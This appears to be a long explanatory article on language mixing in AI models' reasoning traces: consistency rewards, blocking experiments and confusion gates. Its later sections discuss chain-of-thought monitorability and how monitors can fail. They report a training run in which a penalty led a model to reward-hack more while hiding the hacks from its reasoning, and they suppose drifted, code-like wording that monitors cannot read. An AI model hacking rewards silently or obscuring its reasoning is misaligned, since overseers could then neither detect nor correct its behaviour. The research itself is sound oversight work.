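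The reward also lowers accuracy only slightly when there is little drift to correct. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park and colleagues added a language-consistency reward to the small Qwen model's training on easy Korean problems. On general-knowledge questions, the share of Korean words rose only from 71.6% to 75.2%, and accuracy fell from 31.5% to 31.0%. Llama, trained on Ukrainian problems without the reward, drifted almost completely to English. Adding the reward prevented nearly all of that drift but reduced the gain in accuracy.

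Some models may not need the reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and then rewarded only correct answers, and 98.2% of its reasoning on Greek questions stayed in Greek. The model that Li, Li and colleagues trained started out using the requested language just as consistently, but returned to English when only correct answers were rewarded. One possible reason is that its English attempts earned more reward, because 21.1% of its non-English attempts had been getting stuck in loops or running out of space, compared with 3.2% of its English ones.

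### What the rewards detect

All of these rewards detect which language a text is in without assessing whether a switch was useful. Under DeepSeek's formula, the word "undefined" in a Chinese trace lowers the reward as much as any other English word, even if it is clearer than the Chinese alternatives and the other word comes from a leftover heading such as "Final Answer".

Models with high compliance may still mix languages. Li, Li and colleagues counted a trace as being in the requested language if at least half of its sentence-like segments were, so a trace with 40% of its segments in English could pass. Dobler and colleagues assigned each trace to a single language category, which can show whether a model reasons mainly in Thai or English but can miss an occasional foreign word.

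A developer who cares only about what the user reads can apply the reward to the answer alone. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a reward of up to 0.3 points for the share of answer words in the target script, and explicitly allows reasoning in English. The developers skip the reward if the software can't identify the language. This reward doesn't restrict the language of the reasoning trace, but it still penalizes mixing in the answer, even when the mixing is useful. In a ten-word Hindi answer, the name "Python" would lower the reward by 0.03 points. A Hindi reply typed in Latin letters would lose all 0.3 points unless the developer had set Latin as the target script.

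Lundin and colleagues reward similarity to a Swahili reference solution instead of using a language detector. Their formula is

reward = format × (0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × correct)

where "format" is 1 or 0 and "similarity" measures how many short sequences of characters and words the two texts share. A foreign term that also appears in the reference would earn credit, so this reward could tolerate some legitimate mixing. But it would also favor the wording of the reference over an equally good explanation in different words.

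The trained model solved 79.2% of the Swahili mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for GPT-4o, which lost some points for not following the answer format. Two native speakers, both co-authors of the study, then compared the models' solutions without knowing which model had written them, and still preferred GPT-4o's overall.

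## Whether mixing helps or harms the reasoning

Mixing languages sometimes helps a model reason, but most of the measured benefit seems to come from using a language the model reasons well in, usually English, rather than from alternating between languages. The clearest case of a mixture beating each language alone is in models trained on English reasoning that keeps key terms in Korean.

### Blocking a language while the model reasons

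Researchers can test whether mixing affects accuracy by preventing it and seeing which answers change. Constrained decoding prevents mixing by setting the scores of forbidden tokens so low that their probabilities become zero, then rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model reasoning in Chinese about division by zero gives "undefined" a probability of 60%, 无意义 25% and 未定义 15%. With English blocked, 无意义 rises to 62.5% and 未定义 to 37.5%, and the model has to continue from a word it probably would not have chosen.

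Li and colleagues tried this on QwQ-32B-Preview, which had often switched to English on the Chinese MATH500 problems. The model solved 90.6% of them when it was free to mix languages, but accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500, when the software allowed only Chinese and mathematical notation. The drop is statistically significant (p = 0.0017).

The result shows that this model does worse in pure Chinese than in Chinese with some English. It doesn't show that mixing beats a single language, because the same model solved 92.6% of the problems when it received them in English, where it almost never switched languages. Only 4.28% of the tokens in its answers to the Chinese problems were in English, so a few English terms, or a complete switch on a few hard problems, were apparently enough to close most of the gap between pure Chinese and English.

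On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. The model solved 87.7% of the Chinese versions and 84.3% of the English ones. Li and colleagues infer that it switched to English out of habit, even where English was the weaker choice. Each question counts for about 0.85 percentage points, so this gain is much weaker evidence than the drop on MATH500.

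Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens could also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to language, by pushing the model into text it rarely produces. The Gaokao result is some evidence against this, since the same restriction did no harm there. A better control would block the model's preferred Chinese word at similar points, forcing it to use a Chinese synonym, and measure how much accuracy falls.

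### Predicting which switches help

If some switches help and others harm, a model might do better by keeping only the helpful ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, that uses QwQ's internal activity at the point of a switch to predict the switch's effect.

To make the training labels, they completed each solution from the same point with and without a switch, and compared the final answers. Where the model had switched on its own, they blocked the switch at that one token and then let the model continue freely. Where it had stayed in one language but might easily have switched, they forced it to. They found these places with a measure of indecision:

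indecision = (p_en + p_zh) × (−q_en log₂ q_en − q_zh log₂ q_zh)

p_en and p_zh are the probabilities that the next token is English or Chinese, and q_en and q_zh are those probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The measure is 1, its maximum, when each language has a probability of 50%. It is 0.76 when English has 30%, Chinese has 50% and symbols have the remaining 20%.

A language switch counted as beneficial if the model reached the right answer only with it, harmful if the model reached the right answer only without it, and neutral otherwise. Of about 12,000 positions in the MATH500 solutions, 80.3% were neutral, 10.5% beneficial and 9.2% harmful.

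The near-equal shares of beneficial and harmful switches are a reason for caution. Changing any word in a long solution can change the rest of it, for better or worse, and substituting a synonym in the same language might change just as many answers. Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. In training their probe, they also treated a switch as more likely to be beneficial if blocking it made the solution much longer, so the probe may partly have learned to prefer short solutions.

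During generation, the probe blocked language switches it predicted would be harmful and forced ones it predicted would help. Across five random train-test splits, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions (standard deviation 2.12). Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 questions, so 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, a probe trained on the Gaokao questions raised accuracy by 3.33 points, which is one problem out of 30.

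Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions directly, adding a point for each good intervention and subtracting one for each bad one. On unseen Gaokao questions, the average score per position was 0.00014. The probe's good and bad choices almost cancelled out, so it is hard to see how it could have raised accuracy there by choosing switches well.

Some of the switches look sensible. The probe changed 柯西-施瓦茨不等式 to "Cauchy-Schwarz inequality", and it replaced a Chinese word with "notation", matching the English word used a sentence earlier. It also changed the Chinese word for "elegant" to English. Li and colleagues suggest that the English word sounds less immodest when describing one's own solution, which might matter to a human writer but seems unlikely to help solve a trigonometry problem.

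### A better language or a mixture

Wang and colleagues tested which script models should reason in. They gave logic puzzles about knights and knaves to three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and allowed only certain scripts during the reasoning. The models could write the final answer in any script. Latin script probably meant mostly English. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over the three models.

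| Prompt language | No restriction | Prompt's own script | Latin only | Chinese characters only | Latin and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 | 57 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 | 45 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 | 82 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 | 71 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 | 66 |

For Hindi puzzles, Latin-only reasoning raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. The 70-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, from 33% of the puzzles solved to 71%. Some of that gain may have come from finishing more often. Without a restriction, this model reached an answer on only about three-quarters of the puzzles, and unfinished attempts counted as wrong.

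If mixing itself helped, models should have done better with both Latin and Chinese scripts available than with the better of the two alone. They never did better by more than a point, and for Arabic and Japanese they did clearly worse. This result suggests that the Hindi gains came from reasoning in a stronger language, though the test isn't perfect, because a model allowed to use both scripts might still use only one.

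In one exception, models allowed to use both Arabic and Chinese scripts solved an average of 50% of the Arabic puzzles, compared with 45% in Latin script. The 32-billion-parameter model accounts for this gain, since it solved 81% with both scripts but only 37% with Arabic alone and 45% with Chinese alone. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 31% with both scripts but 55% in Latin script. So a mixture can sometimes work much better than either script alone, but nobody has explained why it did here.

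The table also shows that making a model reason in the user's script lowered accuracy in Hindi from 35% to 5%. In Arabic and Japanese, accuracy changed by two points or less, which suggests that blocking tokens does not always do much damage by itself. But accuracy was still 16 points lower in Arabic and 20 points lower in Japanese than with Latin-only reasoning.

Blocking everything except Chinese characters lowered accuracy on the Chinese puzzles by only a point, compared with the 5.6 points QwQ lost on MATH500. Puzzles about liars need few technical terms, and these models mixed languages fairly little when the prompt was in Chinese, so the restriction affected less of their output.

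Larger models may gain less from a change of language. Without any restriction, the full R1 solved 93% of the Hindi puzzles and 98% of the English ones, which leaves little room for improvement. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model solved 33% in Hindi and 81% in English. Newer models don't always have a smaller gap between languages, though. Qwen3-32B, released a few months after R1, solved 99% of the puzzles in English and only 26% in Hindi. The experiments with blocked tokens all used models from 2024 and 2025, so finding out how much the choice of language still matters would require repeating them on current models.

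Training experiments also favor English reasoning for some other languages. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, found that English reasoning worked better than Korean reasoning even when the prompts were in Korean. The researchers machine-translated 30% of their English traces into Korean and had 30 Korean annotators review samples, but training on the translations brought little improvement. They suspect translation made the reasoning less natural. They eventually trained the model on 20,000 Korean prompts with English reasoning and Korean answers.

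In that design, neither the trace nor the answer needs to mix languages. But a rule requiring the trace to be in the prompt's language would penalize every response, even though the user gets the answer they wanted.

### Which switches go with right answers

Blocking a language treats all switches alike. Lin and Jurgens compared kinds of switching by checking which accompanied correct answers in their CORE traces.

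The analysis used a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a right answer, p / (1 − p), from the features of the trace. A coefficient of β multiplies the odds by e^β. The regression adjusts for the model, the dataset, the prompt language and the individual question. This only partly answers the objection that hard questions cause both more mixing and more mistakes, because a question can be hard for one model and easy for another. A model may also start to switch languages after its reasoning has already gone wrong.

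Lin and Jurgens then repeated the analysis on a larger collection called ENCORE. It has 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in Hindi, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba.

| Feature of the switching | Association with right answers in CORE | Association in ENCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Switched words used accurately | Positive | Positive (β = 0.20) |
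| Frequent changes of language from word to word | Not significant | Negative (β = −0.15) |
| Uneven, "bursty" switching | Negative | Slightly positive (β = 0.05) |
| Fluency | Not significant | Slightly negative (β = −0.08) |

Accuracy is the only feature whose association has the same direction in both collections. It measures whether the switched words have the right meaning, while fluency measures whether the text reads smoothly. A response can be fluent but inaccurate. In CORE, for example, the reasoning in response to Burmese prompts was fluent but often used the wrong terms.

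Burstiness depends on the lengths of the stretches in each language. If μ is their average length and σ their standard deviation, then

burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Four stretches of 10 words each have a burstiness of −1, while stretches of 1, 1, 1 and 37 words have the same average length but a burstiness of about 0.22. Lin and Jurgens conclude from the negative association in CORE that random switching doesn't help. The association was positive in ENCORE, so the evidence against erratic switching is weak.

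Lin and Jurgens didn't expect the two collections to agree completely, because the models, languages and questions differ. Most of ENCORE comes from fine-tuned versions of three models, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

The main language of the trace mattered more than any of these features. In ENCORE, traces mainly in English were more likely to be right than traces mainly in the prompt language (β = 0.65). If a trace in the prompt language has a 50% chance of being right, a similar trace in English would have about a 66% chance. The chance would be 55% for a trace whose switched words were one standard deviation more accurate, and 46% for a trace that switched languages one standard deviation more often.

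A more even balance of languages was also associated with correct answers in ENCORE (β = 0.24). This is compatible with the result for frequent switching, because a trace can be balanced and still switch languages rarely. For example, a model might restate a long Hindi question in Hindi and then solve the problem in English.

A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each trace and scored accuracy and fluency from 1 to 3. Its fluency scores correlated at only 0.45 with reference scores on another collection of mixed-language text, so the regression could have missed a real effect of fluency. Lin and Jurgens don't report a similar check for accuracy. The model might also give switched words low scores because the reasoning around them is confused, which would make accurate switching look more useful than it is.

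### Training models to mix

Lin and Jurgens also tried to teach better switching. They fine-tuned three models on six kinds of examples:

- reasoning in the prompt language
- reasoning in English
- mixed reasoning written by a stronger model
- English reasoning with half its steps, chosen at random, replaced by translations
- translations of ordinary sentences into English
- translations of exam questions into English

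None of these clearly changed accuracy overall. The estimated effects ranged from a loss of 0.35 percentage points to a gain of 0.25, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The estimated gain was 0.16 points from the stronger model's mixed traces and 0.25 from the randomly mixed ones, so there was no sign that the models learned more from sensible switching than from random switching.

Translating ordinary sentences changed how the models switched languages. They used switched words more accurately and reasoned mainly in English more often. Accuracy rose by 2.26 points in the four languages with the least training text (Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba). But this change was 4.20 points better than the change in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, which implies that accuracy fell by about two points in those three languages.

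The comparison favors translation somewhat. Lin and Jurgens allowed a million tokens for each task in each language, which is enough for far more short sentence pairs than long traces. Since each update used 16 examples, the models trained on translation received many more updates. Models trained on mixed traces might have learned more if they had seen more of them.

Son, Yang and colleagues, in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), had more success with a specific kind of mixture. They instructed a Qwen model to reason in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. When reasoning about Korean housing, for example, the model could keep the word 전세, a lease that the tenant pays for with a large deposit, instead of translating it. This approach is meant to preserve the model's strength in English reasoning while avoiding translation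 errors.

They trained separate versions of Gemma 4B and Kanana 8B to reason in this mixture, in English only, and in Korean only. The mixed version did best in most comparisons. This is better evidence for mixing than the experiments with blocked tokens, because the mixture beat English as well as Korean, the weaker language. It also avoids the objection that blocking disrupts a model's writing, since the models learned each style through training.

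Son, Yang and colleagues then trained nine models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on 260,000 selected examples. The small and medium-sized models improved by an average of 18.6 points across nine benchmarks. Much of this gain could come from the quality of the examples, so it doesn't measure the value of mixing. The study also covers only Korean and English.

A language-consistency reward would work against these traces, since it would penalize a word like 전세.

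### Removing only the unwanted scripts

If some mixing is useful, blocking a whole language is too crude. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team designed their Language Confusion Gate to intervene only at particular tokens. It predicts which scripts are appropriate but, unlike Li and colleagues' probe, does not predict whether a switch would lead to a correct answer.

The gate's training examples cover more than 200 languages. Several rules also limit the damage from a wrong prediction. The software never blocks symbols or the smaller scripts, and it acts only when the model's likely tokens include some in a forbidden script and some in an allowed one. If none are in an allowed script, the gate is probably wrong.

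Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on multilingual exam questions and on programming problems with prompts in Arabic and Hebrew. For the programming problems, the models reasoned before answering.

| Test and model | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, Qwen3-30B | 2.21% → 0.11% | 71.12% → 70.83% |
| Exam, Qwen3-8B | 1.67% → 0.18% | 61.43% → 61.76% |
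| Exam, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87% → 0.07% | 46.12% → 46.34% |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 1.50% → 0.06% | 67.94% → 67.19% |
| Programming, Qwen3-30B | 0.12% → 0.00% | 80.56% → 79.44% |
| Programming, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.38% → 0.06% | 59.88% → 60.19% |

The gate removed most stray characters with little effect on accuracy. The largest drop was 1.12 points, for Qwen3-30B on programming. Stray characters had appeared in only 0.12% of that model's responses, so removing them can't explain the drop. The drop could be due to chance, or the gate could have blocked some useful Latin tokens.

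These results suggest that models don't need occasional stray characters to reason well. They are weaker evidence about longer or more purposeful switches, such as an English theorem name in a Chinese solution. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the gate on Chinese mathematics problems, where blocking all English had lowered QwQ's accuracy.

Other remedies did worse than the gate, which reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of stray Chinese and Japanese characters in translations from 4.5% to 0.1%. Instructing the model to avoid language confusion, with an example, reduced the rate only to 4.2%, as did always choosing the most likely token. ORPO, the preference-tuning method that had almost eliminated confusion in Korean answers, lowered the model's exam accuracy from 61.4% to 57.3%.

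To test whether the gate allowed legitimate switching, Zhang and colleagues used sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, and collected cases in which human annotators had judged Qwen3-8B's use of English to be natural. The gate would have allowed the English in 86.7% of these cases and blocked it in about one in eight.

When Qwen3-8B translated these sentences with the gate on, the share of its translations containing Latin letters fell from 46.34% to 25.90%. Some of the lost switches were surely errors, but 38.36% of the reference translations contained Latin letters. Zhang and colleagues note that the reduced rate is still above Claude Sonnet 4's 23.29%, so a good translator may need fewer words in Latin letters. Neither the reference rate nor Claude's is a correct target, and only a reader who checks the individual words can tell how many of the missing ones belonged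 there.

Because the gate works only on groups of scripts, it would do nothing about a Spanish word in an English sentence. It also treats Chinese and Japanese as one group, so it can't keep Chinese words out of a Japanese answer.

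## What mixing means for people and programs that read the reasoning

A monitor that can read Chinese loses little when a model switches to ordinary Chinese, and machine translation can help a monitor that can't. But translation can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down, and by late 2026 the strongest models could solve much harder problems than before without writing out their working. A rule about language can therefore make a trace easier to read without making it more informative.

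### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a reasoning trace can fail a monitor. The trace may lack the relevant information, which is a failure of faithfulness (how well the trace reflects what drove the answer), or it may contain the information but the monitor can't understand it, which is a failure of legibility.

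Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a Stanford professor picked D, and the model chooses D only because of the note. A monitor reads the trace to find out whether the note influenced the answer. These are four traces the model might have written:

| Trace | Can an English-only reader follow it? | Does it give the real reason? | What would help the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
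| "The professor picked D, so I'll choose D." | Yes | Yes | No help needed |
| 教授选了 D，所以我也选 D。 (the same in Chinese) | No | Yes | A translation |
| "The lantern is D, so I'll choose D," from a model that has come to write "lantern" for "hint" | Only the words | Yes | Working out what "lantern" means |
| "D is the most stable compound, so I'll choose D." | Yes | No | Evidence from outside the trace |

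A reward for reasoning in English would penalize only the Chinese trace, which gives the real reason. It would give full marks to the claim about stable compounds, which reads well but misleads the monitor.

A trace doesn't have to record everything to be useful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace isn't completely faithful, but a monitor can fill in that fact and still follow the working. OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness for this reason, and because faithfulness is much harder to measure.

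Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a monitor that can't read French can't monitor a faithful trace written in French. If the developer switches to a monitor that can, the same trace becomes monitorable without any change to the model that wrote it.

### Ordinary Chinese and words that have drifted

An experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gives some idea of how much translation loses, though they ran it for another purpose. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 reason in Chinese to solve grade-school math problems. Then they gave it the same problems in English, along with its Chinese traces, and asked it to answer immediately. It got 87% right with the original traces and 86% when Google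 Translate had translated them into English.

With Telugu traces, the figures were 41% and 37%. Translation caused a drop of a few points, but the poor quality of the Telugu reasoning caused a much larger one.

These problems are an easy case for translation because much of the working is numbers and a trace usually includes the answer. A monitor looking for an intention to cheat would depend more on wording, which a translator can get wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that anyone with a translation tool can read a trace in standard Chinese.

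A trace whose words have drifted from their ordinary meanings is a different problem. Suppose training taught a model to write "orchard" instead of "remainder". Its working on the earlier math problem might read "2^9 orchard 1, double, orchard 2". Software would label this as English, and a translator would translate "orchard" literally into Chinese or Korean. A reader might guess the meaning from context here, but not if dozens of words had changed.

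Guan and colleagues give reasons reinforcement learning might cause such drift. Ordinary language isn't as compact as it could be, so a limit on trace length favors shorter ways of writing. Random variation in the training updates could also slowly shift the language. They mention recent traces with odd grammar or tokens but don't connect these with language mixing.

The best argument for treating mixing as an early sign of drift is that both can have the same cause. When the trace isn't scored, the model gets no reward for making it readable. A model that writes "undefined" in a Chinese sentence to save a token might later drop its grammar for the same reason.

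But mixing also has more ordinary causes. One Qwen model already mixed languages before any reinforcement learning. The switched words in the earlier examples, even the odd "相似 triangles", also kept their dictionary meanings. Wrong words don't prove drift either, since the wrong terms in CORE's traces for Burmese prompts could just mean that the models knew little Burmese.

Mixing is evidence of drift only to the extent that drifted traces mix languages more often than other traces do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 trace in 100 has drifted, and that 30% of drifted traces mix languages compared with 15% of the others. A mixed trace then has about a 2% chance of having drifted, up from 1%, so mixing could be twice as common in drifted traces and still be a poor warning sign. A developer would learn more by translating a sample of mixed traces and checking whether each step follows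 from the one before.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues proposed scoring a monitor with

monitorability = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the behavior in question that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 traces, and the model misbehaved in 100 of them. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Its true-positive rate is 0.80, its true-negative rate is 855 / 900 = 0.95, and its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that never flags anything scores zero, even though it is right about 900 of the 1,000 traces.

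The score also allows comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. If a second model misbehaved in only 10 of 1,000 traces and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, the monitor's score would still be 0.76. But the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 64% to about 14%, so a measure based on that share would make the second model look harder to monitor.

Now suppose the monitor can't read Chinese, and a fifth of the misbehaving traces have the crucial sentence in Chinese. If the monitor misses all of those traces, its true-positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and its score from 0.76 to 0.61. Translating the traces would restore the score, but it wouldn't help if the crucial sentences were missing.

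To calculate the score, researchers need to know what the model really did. OpenAI used three kinds of test, 13 evaluations in all, with GPT-5 Thinking as the usual monitor:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways, and ask whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace.
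- **Outcome-property tests** use cases where the result gives the behavior away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes every test, the model must have cheated.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted option without being influenced by the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. At least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. A monitor that flags 71% or more of the hinted answers gets a detection score of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 / 0.71, or about 0.85.

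The choice of language may matter little to a monitor. Guan and colleagues give an example of an unmonitorable trace from a process test. The trace is in English, and the model seems to use the Chinese remainder theorem, but the text is confusing and never names the theorem. A trace that gave the theorem's Chinese name, 中国剩余定理, would be clearer to any monitor that reads Chinese.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most of the leading models tested could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Monitors also did better when they were more capable or spent more time reasoning.

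Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the training of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and it roughly tracked the length of the traces. Guan and colleagues stress that two runs are too few to settle the matter.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped with monitoring, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning that came before the reply. A developer could ask the question in a language the monitor reads well, but these results don't show whether that would help.

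None of these tests isolates language mixing. Guan and colleagues argue that their scores cover odd-looking traces indirectly, because the score falls if the oddities hide information relevant to monitoring. But many of their prompts, such as stories from Reddit and graduate-level science questions, are in English, and models rarely mix languages when the prompt is in English. The tests could therefore miss a problem that affects users who write in Hindi or Arabic. OpenAI also used only its own models as monitors, and these may be unusually good at interpreting the quirks of related models.

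The closest evidence comes from Yin's comparisons, where AI judges were less accurate on mixed text than on English. Monitors might also do slightly worse on mixed traces, but the judges were choosing between two answers, which is a different task from spotting misbehavior.

A direct test would use mixed-language traces in which researchers already know whether the model misbehaved. The same monitor would evaluate each trace as written, with the foreign parts translated, and paraphrased in the original languages. The paraphrase is a control, because any rewriting can make a muddled sentence clearer. If the monitor's score rose from 0.61 to 0.76 with translation but stayed at 0.61 with paraphrasing, the languages themselves would be the obstacle.

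### Whether answers depend on the trace in every language

Zhao and colleagues inserted a short opening in the desired language at the start of the trace, which usually kept the model reasoning in that language. They then tested faithfulness by checking whether the answer changed when they altered a number in the last sentence of the trace and, in a separate test, when they removed the last third of it.

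The table shows how often four of the models gave the altered number as their answer, in percent.

| Model | English | German | Japanese | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 56 | 57 | 62 | 71 | 53 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 12 | 43 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| Llama 70B, distilled from R1 | 24 | 26 | 31 | 7 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. The results for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model fit this conclusion well, since it copied the error in 12% of cases in English and 40% to 61% in the ten other languages. But the Llama model copied errors less in Chinese than in English, and Qwen3-32B rarely copied them in any of the five languages shown.

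The two tests can also give conflicting results. When the researchers removed the last third of the trace, the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 26 percentage points of accuracy in English and only 14 in Chinese, so by that measure it relied less on its Chinese traces.

Copying a wrong number shows that the answer depends on the last sentence, but not that the trace contains everything that influenced the answer. A model that is bad at arithmetic in Swahili may copy the number because it can't work out a better one. It is also unclear what it means when a model doesn't copy the number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had seen the test problems in training, but removing the last third of the trace lowered Qwen3-32B's score in English by 76 points, which is hard to explain if it had memorized the answers. The model may instead have checked the last line against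 the earlier steps.

The results give one reason besides legibility to care about the language of a trace. If a model needs its written reasoning more in some languages, it may be less able to bypass the trace in those languages. Guan and colleagues note that monitoring is less reliable when a model doesn't need to reason in writing, for example when it only has to lie about finishing a task. But developers wouldn't want to make a model reason in a language it handles poorly just to make it rely more on the trace, because accuracy would suffer. Each trace in this study was meant to be in a single language, so the study can't show whether mixed traces are more or less faithful.

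### The dispute over scoring traces

The case for a language reward is that someone may have to read the trace. DeepSeek and Mistral both added one with readers in mind. Zhao and colleagues also assume that users want to inspect the reasoning in the language of their question. A developer looking for a bug can work faster without a translator, and a cheap monitor may read English much better than Thai. Software can also calculate the reward without interpreting the trace.

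The case against rewarding a trace for its appearance is that a model may learn to write whatever its grader rewards. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from across the field (2025) call monitorability potentially fragile and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on the trace. In this view, a trace is informative because the model gains nothing by making it look good, so any reward for its appearance makes it less informative.

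Google accidentally provided some evidence in a training run where a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) also reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa described the run in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

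The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model openly discussed 61% fewer hacks. If there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. Most of the change would come from additional silent hacks. This rough calculation treats the signs of hacking as a count of hacks, which may not be exact.

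In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But this was a small run that was not part of any production model, and Google hasn't shown that a large model would respond as strongly.

A penalty on language may be less harmful than a penalty on content. A model can avoid Google's accidental content penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A reward for English gives the model no direct reason to hide its plans, because it can write the same thought in English, and "I'll skip the failing test" earns the same language score as "I'll fix the failing test."

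A language reward could still indirectly make reasoning harder to monitor. A model that reasons badly in the required language might write less, and shorter traces are generally harder to monitor. It might also do more of the reasoning without writing it down, then add a tidy account in the required language. Neither effect is certain, and a fair test would compare monitorability as well as accuracy with and without the language reward.

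The form of the reward also matters, because some rewards respond to what the reasoning says as well as to its language. A program that counts words by language ignores their meaning. An AI judge asked to score the language might also give lower scores to traces with alarming content, and the model could learn to leave such content out. The alignment score in *Think Natively* depends on content by design, even though its purpose is to help the model reason in the user's language.

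Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the traces became much shorter. In another run, they penalized any mention of three topics, including reward hacking, and monitorability fell slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations.

They suggest that narrow pressure may not teach a model to obscure everything, which is somewhat reassuring about a language reward. But they also suspect the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training. A language reward affects nearly every sentence of every trace, so its effect could be larger even though its aim is narrow.

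Some researchers favor scoring traces in a way that makes them more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the trace

If a model is equally likely to answer A or B, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the trace makes A 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the trace has supplied 0.53 bits. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to suit a particular one. It improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less informative through earlier training. In models without this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

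This result contradicts the strongest version of the case against scoring, that any pressure on a trace makes it less useful. But it doesn't support a language reward. Translating a trace without loss leaves its mutual information unchanged, and in theory so would writing it in a private code. The mutual-information reward targets missing information, while a language reward targets legibility, so success with one is little evidence that the other would work.

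A developer can also make traces readable without scoring them. Software can translate a copy for the user or the monitor and leave the original unchanged. If users see only a summary of the reasoning, the summary can be in their language whatever languages the trace uses. Translation can hide an ambiguity or introduce an error, so a monitor should also have access to the original.

Keeping the original reasoning has another advantage if mixing turns out to be a warning sign. A developer who counts language switches without penalizing them can notice a sudden rise and investigate. A reward that removes the switches also removes that signal, possibly without changing whatever caused them.

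Guan and colleagues note that training on final answers can also affect the reasoning, so a developer who scores only answers may still change the trace. Rewarding answers in Korean, for example, might bring more Korean into the trace, though probably less than rewarding it there directly would.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues called the reasoning trace the most informative signal available to monitors. They interviewed 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. They concluded that watching only a model's actions provides a minimum of oversight but isn't enough. According to AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing methods still largely worked well.

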